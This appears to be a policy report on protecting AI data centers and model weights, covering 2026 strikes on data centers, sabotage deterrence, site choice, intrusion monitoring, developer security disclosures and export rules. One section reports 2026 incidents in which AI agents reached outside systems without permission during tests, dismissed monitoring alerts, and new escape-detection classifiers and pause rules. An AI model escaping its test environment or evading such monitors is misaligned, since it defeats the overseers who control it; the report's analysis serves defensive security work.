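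A frontier training run usually fills one campus, so it has less protection than a cloud customer who uses several zones. The developer can still save the checkpoint by storing a copy elsewhere. The full 14 TB checkpoint of the reference model takes about three hours to copy to another region at 10 gigabits per second. Under the 10-megabit-per-second egress limit discussed earlier, it would take 130 days, so a developer with such a limit has to send encrypted drives. If a courier leaves once a day and an attack destroys the campus, the developer loses at most a day or two of training progress, plus the time needed to find another cluster.

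### Russia and Ukraine

On September 23, 2026, a Russian attack destroyed the Kyiv data center of MiroHost, a Ukrainian web-hosting company, while its staff were sheltering elsewhere. The company had reserved computing capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia, so only about one customer in 20 was affected, according to Stokel-Walker's *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?*, a Scientific American article in Ukrainian translation. AWS's customers in Bahrain could also move to capacity elsewhere, but nobody had reserved it for them.

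Two days later, another attack hit Kyiv's Solomianskyi district. It killed at least three people and injured seven, according to TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026). *Russia bombs Ukrainian data centers in latest escalation* (Morales, 2026) reports that the strikes cut the connections of 100,000 households and that Ukrainian firms began moving data abroad. Russia argued that Ukrainian military intelligence had used the site.

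In October, Ukrainian drones struck three data centers of Yandex, a Russian company that runs a search engine and many other online services. The largest, in Sasovo, holds tens of thousands of servers. It houses two of Yandex's three AI supercomputers, Chervonenkis and Lyapunov, which the company used to train its YandexGPT models. Chervonenkis ranked 19th in the world in 2021 but would have ranked 101st by 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers*. The third supercomputer, Galushkin, is in Vladimir, where the drones hit another of the three data centers.

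These are the first known strikes on sites that hold a leading AI developer's training computers, though nobody outside Yandex knows whether the computers survived. According to Tom's Hardware, the size of the fire makes their survival unlikely. In mitk.am's Armenian-language article *Ինչու են տվյալների կենտրոնների վրա Ուկրաինայի կողմից հարվածները իրական խնդիր Ռուսաստանի* (2026), the Russian researcher Oleg Shakirov infers significant damage because two of the sites were still offline, but says nobody really knows how much. Sanctions and high world demand would make replacement computers hard to buy.

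The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack* reported that the target of the Sasovo strike was also unclear at first, because the data center shares its grounds with a sanctioned machine-tool factory that supplies the Russian defense industry. A senior official familiar with the operation later told a reporter that Ukraine wanted to show Russia that both sides could play this game. The official was anonymous, but the strikes on two other Yandex sites are hard to explain as failed attempts to hit a factory.

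Ukraine then attacked a data center in the Saratov region belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. A bank executive said operations weren't affected. Mint describes the site as still under construction, which would explain why.

### Threats inside the United States

People in the United States have attacked the grid that data centers depend on, though no foreign military has struck a data center there. In 2013, rifle fire damaged 17 transformers at a substation near San Jose, California. The utility rerouted power and avoided a large blackout, but repairs took almost four weeks. In December 2022, gunfire at two substations in North Carolina cut off power to about 45,000 customers, some of them for days. In November 2024, the FBI arrested a man whom prosecutors accused of planning to fly a drone carrying explosives into a Nashville substation.

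Pendley and the Nashville suspect both asked other people for help, and the FBI caught them through those people. Arrest records are therefore most informative about plotters who tell others their plans. The police have never publicly identified the San Jose attackers, who apparently did not ask an informant for help.

Distance from a battlefield gives less protection than it used to. Bisnow notes that Ukraine has hit targets more than a thousand miles inside Russia with long-range drones, and has also smuggled short-range drones into the country and launched them there. Smuggled drones worry US analysts more, because they require no missile force and could work against a campus in Texas or Louisiana. This concern is based on attacks elsewhere, and no such attack on an American data center is known.

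### Would the threat of sabotage deter anyone?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states would use attacks on data centers to keep each other in check. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one state tried to build an AI system that would let it dominate the others, or that it might lose control of, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could start with spying and covert cyberattacks, move on to open ones, and bomb the data centers as a last resort. A state that expected this would hold back, much as nuclear powers hold back from a first strike.

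A simple condition shows what has to be true. Let p be the chance that rivals notice the project and sabotage it successfully, D the delay this causes, and A the lead the project would otherwise gain. Leaving aside retaliation and other costs, the threat deters only if

p × D > A

Suppose a state hopes to gain a lead of six months, and sabotage would delay it by 12 months. If the probability p of that delay is 30 percent, the expected delay is only 3.6 months, so the state goes ahead. If p is 70 percent, the expected delay is 8.4 months, and the state should hold back.

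Gladstone AI, the consultancy behind the assessment that TIME described, claims that one kind of attack costing as little as $20,000 could take a $2 billion data center offline for six months to a year. This suggests that D is large and the attack is cheap. If the data center lasts five years, six idle months waste about $200 million, or 10,000 times the cost of the attack. Gladstone withheld the method, which is responsible but means that outsiders can't check the claim.

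Critics doubt that threats of sabotage would reliably deter states from building superintelligence. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states can't see each other's progress well enough. Outsiders can count buildings and estimate chips, but satellite images don't show improvements in training methods. A state might therefore miss a real breakthrough or bomb a harmless project. *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, adds that sabotage may only delay a project, and that there is no agreement on which step would trigger an attack. Nuclear deterrence had a clearer trigger and a much more certain punishment. Hendrycks has replied that states often deter each other without precise red lines, and that large AI projects are hard to hide from spies.

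The events of 2026 support the claim about cost and delay. Some AWS services had not recovered after six months, and the drones probably cost far less than the damage. But Iran launched the drones in an open war, at sites within easy range, and said it was punishing support for US forces. It wasn't trying to prevent an AI breakthrough. A covert attack on a guarded campus in peacetime would probably be harder.

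Deterrence itself has less support. Russia struck Ukrainian data centers even though Ukraine had already shown that it could reach deep into Russia. Ukraine struck back in kind, and no report so far shows that this made either side stop. The uncertainty about Yandex's supercomputers is a further problem, because a state that can't tell how much it destroyed doesn't know how much time it gained and may feel it has to strike again. On this evidence, developers should plan for sabotage in wartime but shouldn't count on the threat of it to restrain their rivals.

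### Choosing a site

In September 2026, six people told Reuters that the UAE government was revising its plan for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which American companies are helping to build. Four of them said the campus would probably become a network of data centers across the country, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. The company leading the project said work was progressing as planned. NDTV Profit's *UAE Rethinks Blueprint For US-Backed AI Hub Amid Iran Attack Fears* reports that construction of the first gigawatt is expected to continue at its original site, near an air base that hosts US troops and has come under attack.

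A data center's risk of attack depends on its neighbors and customers as well as its distance from a hostile border. Under the Geneva Conventions, an attacker may treat a data center as a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. Kubo Mačák, a specialist in the law of war, told reporters in an article carried by mitk.am that running military AI tools could meet this test. The Intercept (2026) suggests that the Pentagon's growing use of AI could create many lawful targets in the United States. An operator can reduce this risk by keeping military work in separate buildings, ideally on separate campuses, though an enemy may not know which buildings do military work or may ignore the distinction.

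Distance also gives defenders more time to find a drone and shoot it down. A drone flying at 180 kilometers per hour needs 83 minutes to cover 250 kilometers and almost nine hours to cover 1,600. This advantage disappears if an attacker launches a small drone from a van outside the fence.

An air-defense system that stops most drones may still fail to protect a data center. If it has a 90 percent chance of stopping each drone and an enemy sends 20, the chance that at least one gets through is 88 percent. One hit on the substation or the cooling plant may be enough to shut down the data center. Governments also have few air-defense systems to spare, because they need them for cities, airports and power stations.

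#### Hardening and dispersal

Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations told Stokel-Walker that most industry standards focus on keeping people out. Operators can still take some inexpensive precautions. Peter Judge of the Uptime Institute, which rates data centers for reliability, suggests screens around generators and ventilation equipment, and nets or covers that block the view from above. Radar, cameras and radio sensors can detect an approaching drone, but aviation law usually prohibits a company from jamming it or shooting it down without official permission, and some drones have no radio link to jam.

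The UAE is also considering blast-resistant concrete and underground halls. Underground halls protect the servers, but a gigawatt site has to release its heat, so much of the cooling equipment must stay on the surface. Building underground makes more sense for a small facility with sensitive data, and Reuters' sources said the most sensitive systems might go inside mountains.

Dispersal limits what one attack can destroy. If the UAE built ten 500-megawatt sites instead of one campus, an attack that destroyed one site would destroy only a tenth of the computing power. But every additional site needs its own guards, secure rooms and vetted staff, and every site that serves a protected model holds a copy of its weights. A developer would therefore choose a few well-guarded sites if it worried mainly about theft, and many sites if it expected missile attacks. In a large country far from any enemy,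 theft is more likely, so it is probably right to keep the weights at a few sites. Spare computing capacity can be more dispersed because it holds no weights.

The Modern War Institute at West Point argues that the United States and China can protect data centers from all but the most aggressive attacks by keeping them deep inside their territory. It adds that if much of the economy comes to depend on a few dozen huge campuses, military planners will have to defend them.

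#### Power, police and firefighters

A campus that relies on one substation can lose all its power to an attack outside its fence. Separate grid connections that arrive by different routes reduce this risk, as does on-site generation if the generators don't share a fuel line or control system. Spare transformers are worth buying early because power equipment takes a long time to arrive.

Remote land is cheap and puts fewer civilians in danger, which is one reason Hendrycks and his coauthors recommend it, but the local police force can be small. Richland Parish, where Meta is building Hyperion, has only about 20,000 residents. A sheriff's office of typical size for that population can't be expected to handle an armed attack alone, so the operator needs its own response force or an agreement with the state police. Germany treats data centers as critical infrastructure with special protection,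 according to DW.

The fire department deserves at least as much attention, because in the UAE it decided when the power went off and when it could come back on. An operator can walk firefighters through the site beforehand, mark switches that isolate one hall at a time, and agree with the department on who may authorize a restart.

#### Moving training and moving service

A developer has more freedom to choose a site for training than for serving users. No customers are waiting for answers during training, so it can be done anywhere that is safe and has enough power. If a site comes under threat, the developer can stop the run, move a 14 TB checkpoint and continue elsewhere. A public service has to keep running during the move. It also holds customers' data, and some customers are legally required to keep theirs in a particular country. AWS mentioned such requirements when it advised customers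 to move their workloads out of the Gulf.

Speed is a weaker reason to keep a service near its users. A signal takes about 50 milliseconds to travel 5,000 kilometers through optical fiber and back. A model generating 50 tokens per second takes ten seconds to produce a 500-token answer, so a user in Dubai would hardly notice that the model was running in Europe.

After a site is lost, though, training can be harder to restore than serving. A service can spread its users over whatever accelerators are free at many sites, but a frontier run needs tens of thousands of them, closely connected and available for months. Few developers keep a second cluster of that size idle. A cheaper arrangement is to use a distant cluster normally for serving and smaller experiments, with contracts that let the developer take it over for training in an emergency. The developer has to test this arrangement in advance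 by moving a real run to the second site and measuring how many days training takes to return to full speed.

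## What operators report about monitoring and inference fleets

Only a data center's operator sees how staff guard model weights from day to day, so most public information on this comes from the developers, some of which is compulsory. A California law requires frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and Anthropic says its own document covers the protection of weights. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with published safety policies. Other disclosures followed incidents in 2026 in which AI agents reached outside systems without permission during tests and training.

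### Promises and self-reports

A developer's statement may be a promise or its own account of what it has done. Findings by outsiders are rare. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists changes the company has already made, while its Frontier Safety Roadmap, updated on October 19, 2026, sets goals with target dates. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes controls in use, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) mainly sets conditions for future models. A letter from the office of US Representative Greg Casar criticizes how long Anthropic took to detect its incidents.

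| Developer | Statement | Kind | Security level claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Two people must authorize sensitive access; the company controls software on staff computers | Self-report | ASL-3, its own standard |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Clusters block outbound traffic by default; fewer accounts have standing access to weights | Self-report | None |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | Central records of all critical AI development by January 1, 2027; isolated inference soon | Promise | None |
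| Casar on Anthropic, 2026 | The earliest incident went undetected for about three months | Outside finding, based on Anthropic's answers | None |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Encrypted weights, approval by several people, detailed logs, physical inspections | Self-report | None; cites SOC 2 and ISO 27001 |
| Google, April 2026 | Security rises with a model's capabilities, or Google judges other security adequate | Promise | Level 2+ for misuse risks |
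| Microsoft, 2025 | Protect high-risk models from most cybercrime groups and insiders | Promise | None |
| Meta, 2025 | Limit high-risk models to a core research team and protect them from theft | Promise | None |
| xAI, 2025 | Security is already sufficient to stop a motivated non-state thief | Self-report | None |

The last three rows come from the companies' own 2025 risk frameworks. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assessed malicious use and loss of control, which concern the model's behavior rather than the security of its weights.

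No developer claims in these statements to have reached a particular RAND level. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for a hypothetical developer and based mainly on the EU's code of practice for AI models, sets SL3 as the minimum and calls for more security when a model poses greater risks. Microsoft's promise comes close to SL3, since it names roughly the same attackers. Google's Level 2+ also comes close, since it adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to RAND's SL2, according to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

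Google can also accept a lower level of security if it matches or exceeds what other developers apply to similar models. It argues that such protections benefit society much less unless the whole industry adopts them. That is true of theft, since a thief can target the developer with the weakest security. But if every developer used this rule, each could cite the others' security to justify its own, and none would have to improve.

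OpenAI's audits provide limited outside evidence of its security. A SOC 2 Type II auditor checks whether a company's controls worked as described over a period of months. ISO 27001 certification covers how the company manages security. Neither measures whether the controls would stop a state attacker. Anthropic says it can't assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

The roadmap also provides some evidence on isolation, which critics of SL5 expected developers to refuse. In May 2026, Anthropic was skeptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had run workloads in prototype environments to measure the lost productivity, and it planned to move some inference into isolated environments soon. It has published no figures for the loss, and it postponed the matching physical controls in favor of other work. Its plan fits the earlier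 argument that serving is easier to isolate than training.

### Joining the records

An operator who wants to catch an intruder inside a cluster has to combine records from many devices. An invented example shows why:

| Time | Source | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10 a.m. | Door | A technician enters the data hall |
| 2:16 | BMC | A server loses power |
| 2:31 | BMC | The server restarts with different firmware |
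| 2:38 | Host (the server's operating system) | An unfamiliar program starts |
| 2:44 | Network card | The server connects to checkpoint storage for the first time |
| 2:45 | Storage | The server reads 40 GB of a checkpoint |

Each of these events is common in a large cluster, but the whole sequence on one machine, with no repair ticket, is a good reason to call the technician. To detect the sequence, the operator needs synchronized clocks and an inventory that links each server's serial number, rack position and network address.

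Intruders can falsify the records of any device they control. Someone who controls the server can change what the host reports, and a compromised BMC can report the wrong firmware version, as iLOBleed did. Monitoring software should therefore compare records from devices that one intruder is unlikely to control together. If the storage system reports sending 40 GB and the network card reports 2 GB for the same transfer, one of the records is wrong. Guo and Tomlinson place auditing and monitoring in the management zone, where an intruder can do the most damage. A second copy of the records, sent through a data diode to a system that cluster administrators can't change, would survive an attack on that zone.

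Collecting a full record of every event is impractical. If each of 100,000 servers recorded 100 events per second at 500 bytes each, the cluster would produce 432 TB of records per day. An operator can instead keep summaries, such as which machines exchanged data and how much, and save full detail only for the machines that hold model weights or keys.

Monitoring also misses any copy of a model that nobody has listed. RAND recommends keeping a central inventory of models in service, checking their integrity regularly, and storing them only on secure servers, never on local devices. Anthropic's broader goal is "eyes on everything," with AI searching the company's central records for security threats and worrying behavior by human and AI insiders.

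### One hundred false alarms per day

Suppose a detector wrongly flags 0.1 percent of healthy servers each day. With 100,000 servers, that makes 100 false alarms per day. The chance that any one alarm is real depends on how rare intrusions are:

P(intrusion | alarm) = d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

Here p is the chance that a given server is newly compromised on a given day, d is the chance that the detector catches it, and f is the false-alarm rate. If an intruder gets into one server every 100 days, p is one in ten million. Even with a detector that catches 99 percent of intrusions, only about one alarm in 10,000 is real.

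At 30 minutes per alarm, the checks take 50 hours per day, or the work of about nine full-time employees, which is affordable. Keeping analysts attentive is harder, because an analyst who handles 16 alarms per shift would see one real intrusion about every three years. Most people would start to expect a harmless explanation, as the guards at Y-12 did.

Requiring two signals before raising an alert greatly reduces false alarms. If an unexpected firmware change and an unusual connection each had a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent and were independent, they would occur together on a healthy server only once every ten days across the cluster. They aren't fully independent, though, because a repair can cause both. The operator would also miss any intruder who triggered only one signal.

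Recent incidents show how people can misjudge a correct alarm. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on June 27, 2026, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by its agents, and on-call staff decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. OpenAI later concluded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", as quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Anthropic also found in a review that staff had wrongly dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives. Such decisions look easier in hindsight than they were, because nobody has published how many similar alerts were harmless.

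### Broken hardware and the cost of stopping

Frequent hardware failures make it hard to notice crashes caused by an intruder. At the rate Meta reported for Llama 3, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have about 47 interruptions per day. If the faults are random, that number typically varies by about seven from day to day. If a saboteur caused one extra crash each day, the operator would need about 423 days of data for the increase in the total to reach three standard deviations, assuming the normal failure rate stayed constant.

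Examining individual machines works better than counting crashes. Technicians usually want to restart a failed server or replace the faulty part as quickly as possible, and either step can destroy evidence. An operator could have security staff examine two randomly chosen failures per day before anyone repairs the machines. Over a year, this would cover about 4 percent of failures. Staff should also examine any server that fails again soon after a repair.

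Pausing a training run in one Abilene building for 30 minutes to investigate an alarm costs roughly $42,000, since the building and its chips lose about $2 million in value per idle day by the earlier estimate. Pausing for each of 100 daily alarms would require 50 hours of pauses per day, so training would never resume. Pausing only for double alarms would take up about 0.2 percent of the run's time. For most alarms, the operator can isolate one server and let a spare take over, but a sign that someone has altered the model may justify stopping the whole run.

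The Foundation for American Innovation recommends written plans for responding to weight theft, checkpoint tampering and manipulated training data. Each plan should name who may stop a run, so that a junior engineer doesn't have to make a decision worth millions of dollars alone at night.

### What developers changed after the incidents

OpenAI has since made pausing the default when staff can't disprove an alert about a critical security violation, whereas in June they needed a reason to stop. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring finds concerning activity by a model. If the alert suggests that the model broke a critical security boundary, safety, security and research staff have another 30 minutes to prove it false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

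The activity can still run for up to an hour, and a thief with a 100-gigabit link needs less than three minutes to copy the 2 TB reference model. With egress limited to 10 megabits per second, only 4.5 GB could leave in that hour, so the alert gives staff time to act only if outbound transfers are slow enough.

OpenAI reports that it has isolated risky workloads from the internet so that one compromised program or service can't open a path out by itself. It also removed potentially vulnerable shared services, reduced standing privileges, and improved its security logs. Monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the inference being monitored, so 1,000 servers running monitored agents need roughly 200 more for monitoring.

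Anthropic says it had relied largely on one layer of defense, correct setup of the test environment. It has since added a classifier that checks for escape attempts in real time. When the classifier flags an action, it blocks it, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside organizations that test Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now agree to use sealed environments with no internet access by default, check the setup before every evaluation, and watch each run live.

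Much of Anthropic's work on its own clusters started earlier. In April 2026, the company began a security effort that eventually moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Besides the default block on outbound traffic, it required internal services to verify each other's identity and expanded monitoring on individual hosts.

Casar argues in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would have caught the incidents, since Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. On August 31, before the letter, Anthropic had said that its internal security played no part because the incidents happened in a third party's environment. Both points are reasonable, since Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after evaluations before the incidents, and even good monitoring of its own clusters couldn't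 catch activity elsewhere.

Developers have also shown some willingness to accept delays. OpenAI paused work on its Astra model that didn't meet stricter controls, including better encryption of weights, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It stopped some training for two weeks and restarted a large run on August 28 under new requirements (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). These are self-reports, and they don't show whether the new controls work. Anthropic plans to work with METR on an independent review of its incidents.

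### Serving from 50 sites

A popular service may run at dozens of sites, each with its own copy of the weights. If each of 50 sites had an independent 1 percent chance of compromise per year, the chance of at least one compromise would be

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39 percent

A thief needs to breach only one site, so adding sites raises the risk of theft even if each new site is as secure as the old ones.

The sites usually run the same software, so their risks aren't really independent. Suppose there is also a 5 percent chance each year that someone exploits a flaw present at all of them. The chance of at least one compromise rises only from 39 to about 43 percent, but the chance of losing all 50 sites in the same year goes from practically zero to 5 percent. Shared software therefore increases the risk of sabotage much more than the risk of theft, which rises modestly. Operators can reduce the sabotage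 risk by updating a few sites first and the rest later, though this leaves known flaws open longer.

Serving a model from fewer, better-protected sites reduces the risk of theft. If each of ten sites has a 0.5 percent chance of theft, the chance of a theft from at least one is about 5 percent. An operator with 50 sites could serve its strongest model from the ten best-protected ones and run smaller models at the other 40. Users would hardly notice the added distance, but the ten sites would need spare capacity for busy hours, and the company will be tempted to use idle accelerators elsewhere. The key service should withhold the strongest model's key from the other 40 sites so that a manager under pressure can't move the traffic there.

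Each approved site should have its own key and its own encrypted copy of the model, so that a thief who gets one site's key can't decrypt a copy taken from another. The operator can also revoke a suspicious site's key remotely, but accelerators that have already loaded the weights keep them in memory. One solution is a lease that the site has to renew every few hours. If the key service refuses to renew it, the servers erase the weights from memory. This requires hardware that an intruder at the site can't easily override, and it doesn't protect weights that have already been copied off the site.

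With a one-hour lease, a cable cut lasting more than an hour would shut down a healthy site, and an attacker could cut the cable deliberately. A 24-hour lease keeps the service running through most outages but gives an intruder up to a day. The key service is also a target, because whoever controls it could shut down the whole fleet. An operator could let one duty officer revoke a single site but require two people to revoke several at once.

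Restoring service can be slow too. Downloading a new copy of the model may take only minutes, but staff first have to find out how the intruder got in. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether answers in its live service come from a specific set of weights, which would help confirm that a restored site is running the right model. The company also signs all its internal token traffic to detect altered messages. So far, it has found one rare, harmless fault this way.

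## Foreign hosts and outside operators

A developer can check and revoke only what its contracts and the equipment allow, and other companies own much of that equipment. At Stargate Abilene, for example, OpenAI doesn't own the chips it uses. If the site is abroad, the host government also has legal and physical power over everyone there.

### Who controls the machines

A developer that doesn't build its own data center can rent computing from a large cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft, or from a specialist GPU cloud such as CoreWeave, which mainly rents out accelerators. With colocation, the developer installs its own servers in a data center where it rents space, power and cooling. The table shows typical arrangements, though contracts differ.

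| | Own site | Large cloud | GPU cloud | Colocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Developer | Cloud company or its landlord | Often a landlord | Landlord, though the tenant may lock its own cage |
| Management network | Developer | Cloud company | GPU cloud | Tenant |
| Firmware | Developer | Cloud company | GPU cloud, sometimes the customer | Tenant |
| Keys | Developer | Customer or cloud company | Depends on the contract | Tenant |
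| Repair staff | Developer and suppliers | Cloud company and contractors | GPU cloud, landlord or server maker | Tenant, or landlord's technicians on request |

A developer that uses a GPU cloud can be exposed to security failures at two companies, the GPU cloud that controls the servers and the landlord that controls the building. The developer often has a contract only with the GPU cloud, so it can inspect the landlord's guards and locks only if the GPU cloud has secured that right.

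Holding the encryption keys doesn't fully protect a cloud customer, because whoever controls a server's baseboard management controller (BMC) and firmware could change what the server does after it receives the key.

### What filings, audits and contracts reveal

CoreWeave's March 2025 prospectus shows how one cluster can involve several companies. At the end of 2024, CoreWeave had 32 data centers and more than 250,000 GPUs, and it relied on landlords for buildings. Microsoft provided 62 percent of its revenue that year, so a Microsoft customer's work could run on CoreWeave's servers in a third company's building. CoreWeave also disclosed material weaknesses in its financial controls, including controls over its accounting IT systems. This doesn't show that its GPU clusters were insecure, but controls can fall behind when a company grows as fast as CoreWeave did.

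Companies write such filings for investors, so the filings show which companies depend on which others but include very little about guards or networks. US securities rules also let companies redact commercially sensitive terms from the contracts they file.

Audits have a similar gap, because a SOC 2 report may use the "carve-out" method, which leaves out the controls of the audited company's suppliers. A GPU cloud provider that rents data center space can therefore have a clean report that doesn't cover the landlord's physical access controls. A customer should also ask for the landlord's report, and check which duties each report assigns to the customer.

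WilmerHale advises owners, operators, cloud providers and tenants to agree on who approves access, checks customers, reports incidents, preserves evidence and handles recovery. If the contract doesn't require a GPU cloud to preserve evidence, its technician can correctly replace the board in a failed server to meet a repair deadline before a developer who suspects tampering can examine it.

### Microsoft's digital escorts

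In July 2025, ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China for years to help maintain US Defense Department cloud systems. The engineers were not allowed to log in themselves. They described the problem and supplied commands, which an American with a security clearance, called a digital escort, entered into the system.

The arrangement met the requirement that a cleared American handle the access, but many escorts couldn't judge what they were typing. Some were former soldiers with little coding experience who earned little more than the minimum wage. One told ProPublica that escorts trusted the engineers but couldn't tell whether the work was malicious.

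Microsoft said its foreign staff had no direct access to customers' data and that the program followed government requirements. Within days of ProPublica's report, it stopped using engineers in China for this work. ProPublica later found that a security plan Microsoft had given the Defense Department mentioned escorts but not that engineers were in China. In August, the department sent Microsoft a formal letter of concern and demanded an outside audit.

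No public evidence shows that anyone used the program for spying or sabotage. But a customer with unusually strict rules and strong bargaining power didn't know who was maintaining its systems. An AI developer should ask its cloud provider where remote engineers work and who employs them. It can also limit them to commands that its own engineers have approved, and have someone qualified review recordings of their sessions.

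### The agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia

In May 2025, the United States and the UAE announced an AI partnership and plans for a 5-gigawatt campus near Abu Dhabi. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) gives the campus's original area as about 26 square kilometers. The Emirati company G42 would build the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. The UAE's national security adviser, who is also the president's brother, controls G42, so the landlord would have close ties to the host government.

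Saudi Arabia's state-backed company Humain announced chip purchases the same week, starting with 18,000 NVIDIA GB300 accelerators. Sources differ on its planned capacity. The Middle East Institute's *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* gives a target of 1.9 gigawatts by 2030, while *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war*, by Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues, reports plans for more than 6 gigawatts but gives no completion date.

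The two governments published few details about security. The UAE promised to align its national security rules more closely with American ones and prevent the diversion of US technology. It also promised to fund data centers in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department approved exports equivalent to up to 35,000 GB300 chips each for G42 and Humain. The approvals required "rigorous" security and reporting, but the public announcement didn't include the specific requirements.

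Microsoft's earlier deal with G42 gives a better idea of possible conditions. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, the companies signed an assurance agreement that carried financial penalties and that Microsoft could enforce through arbitration in London. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that Microsoft was considering a "vault within a vault", a separate part of the data center where physical access to chips and weights would be restricted. That would resemble a Weight Enclave inside someone else's building. It would limit what G42's staff could reach, but the outer building, the power supply and the police would remain under Emirati control.

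### Export licenses after the AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 sorted countries into tiers and required licenses to export advanced chips. It also controlled the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, then formally replaced it in November 2026. Between those dates, it issued a separate rule for the UAE, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026).

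| Recipient of advanced AI chips | License needed? |
|---|---|
| UAE government agencies | No |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42, in the UAE | No, until April 6, 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, in the UAE | No |
| Other companies in the UAE | Yes, unless the US government approves them |
| Companies in Saudi Arabia | Yes |
| Companies in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Yes, except US-based companies |
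| Data centers anywhere that give a Chinese company more than 12 million TPP | Yes |

G42 and Core42 can keep their status after April 2027 if they become US companies, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026). The Wall Street Journal article *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, published in Hindustan Times, reports that G42 plans to become one, with mostly American investors. New owners could change how the company behaves, but its buildings and local staff would still be subject to Emirati law.

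The UAE rule governs who may receive chips but doesn't specify how recipients should guard a building, separate a network or protect weights. Other companies that seek approval undergo a case-by-case review of their compliance record. A decision is due within 30 days, which leaves little time to test a site's defenses.

The November rule adds a control on remote access, because a company can use a chip without possessing it. The limit also applies to customers from Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that 12 million TPP (total processing performance, the export rules' measure of computing power) equals about 750 NVIDIA H100 chips. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and a customer uses 40 percent of that, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take more than ten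 years on 750 chips. But those chips have 60 TB of memory, enough for 30 copies of the 2 TB reference model. The limit therefore hinders training a frontier model far more than running a stolen one.

Suppliers must check who owns or controls a data center's customers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that if the data center withholds this information, the law presumes the supplier knows of a prohibited use. The limit covers linked sites as a whole, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting one customer's work between connected buildings. The customer might still rent smaller amounts from several unrelated operators, though training one large model that way would be hard.

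The rule could face a legal challenge. The Commerce Department's export agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), had previously advised that providing computing power was not subject to its regulations. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had also supported a bill to extend its authority. In its announcement, BIS (2026) said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement within the government.

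The rule also removed the specific control on exporting model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). US chip rules can still influence where a developer trains or serves a model, but the developer now largely decides whether to send the model's weights to a site in the Gulf.

#### Foreign money at American sites

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) can review deals that give a foreign investor control of a US business, as well as certain foreign purchases and leases of US land near military bases. In sensitive sectors, a minority stake can also require review if it comes with a board seat, access to unpublished technical information or a say in important decisions.

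In May 2024, President Biden ordered a Chinese-owned cryptocurrency mining company to sell land within a mile of a nuclear missile base in Wyoming. The New York Times had reported that Microsoft, which ran a data center nearby, had warned the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) about the site. The order came about two years after the company bought the land, so a CFIUS review may not prevent a bad siting decision, even if it can correct one later.

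### The state of Stargate UAE

In September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI hadn't signed a lease for its share of the Abu Dhabi campus, roughly 20 percent. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI freezes mega-deal for Abu Dhabi data center* says that security concerns after the Iranian strikes had delayed the contract. According to Prime's *OpenAI приостановила планы по аренде центра обработки данных в ОАЭ* (2026), the Journal wrote that the deal appeared to be on hold and that OpenAI hadn't responded to its questions.

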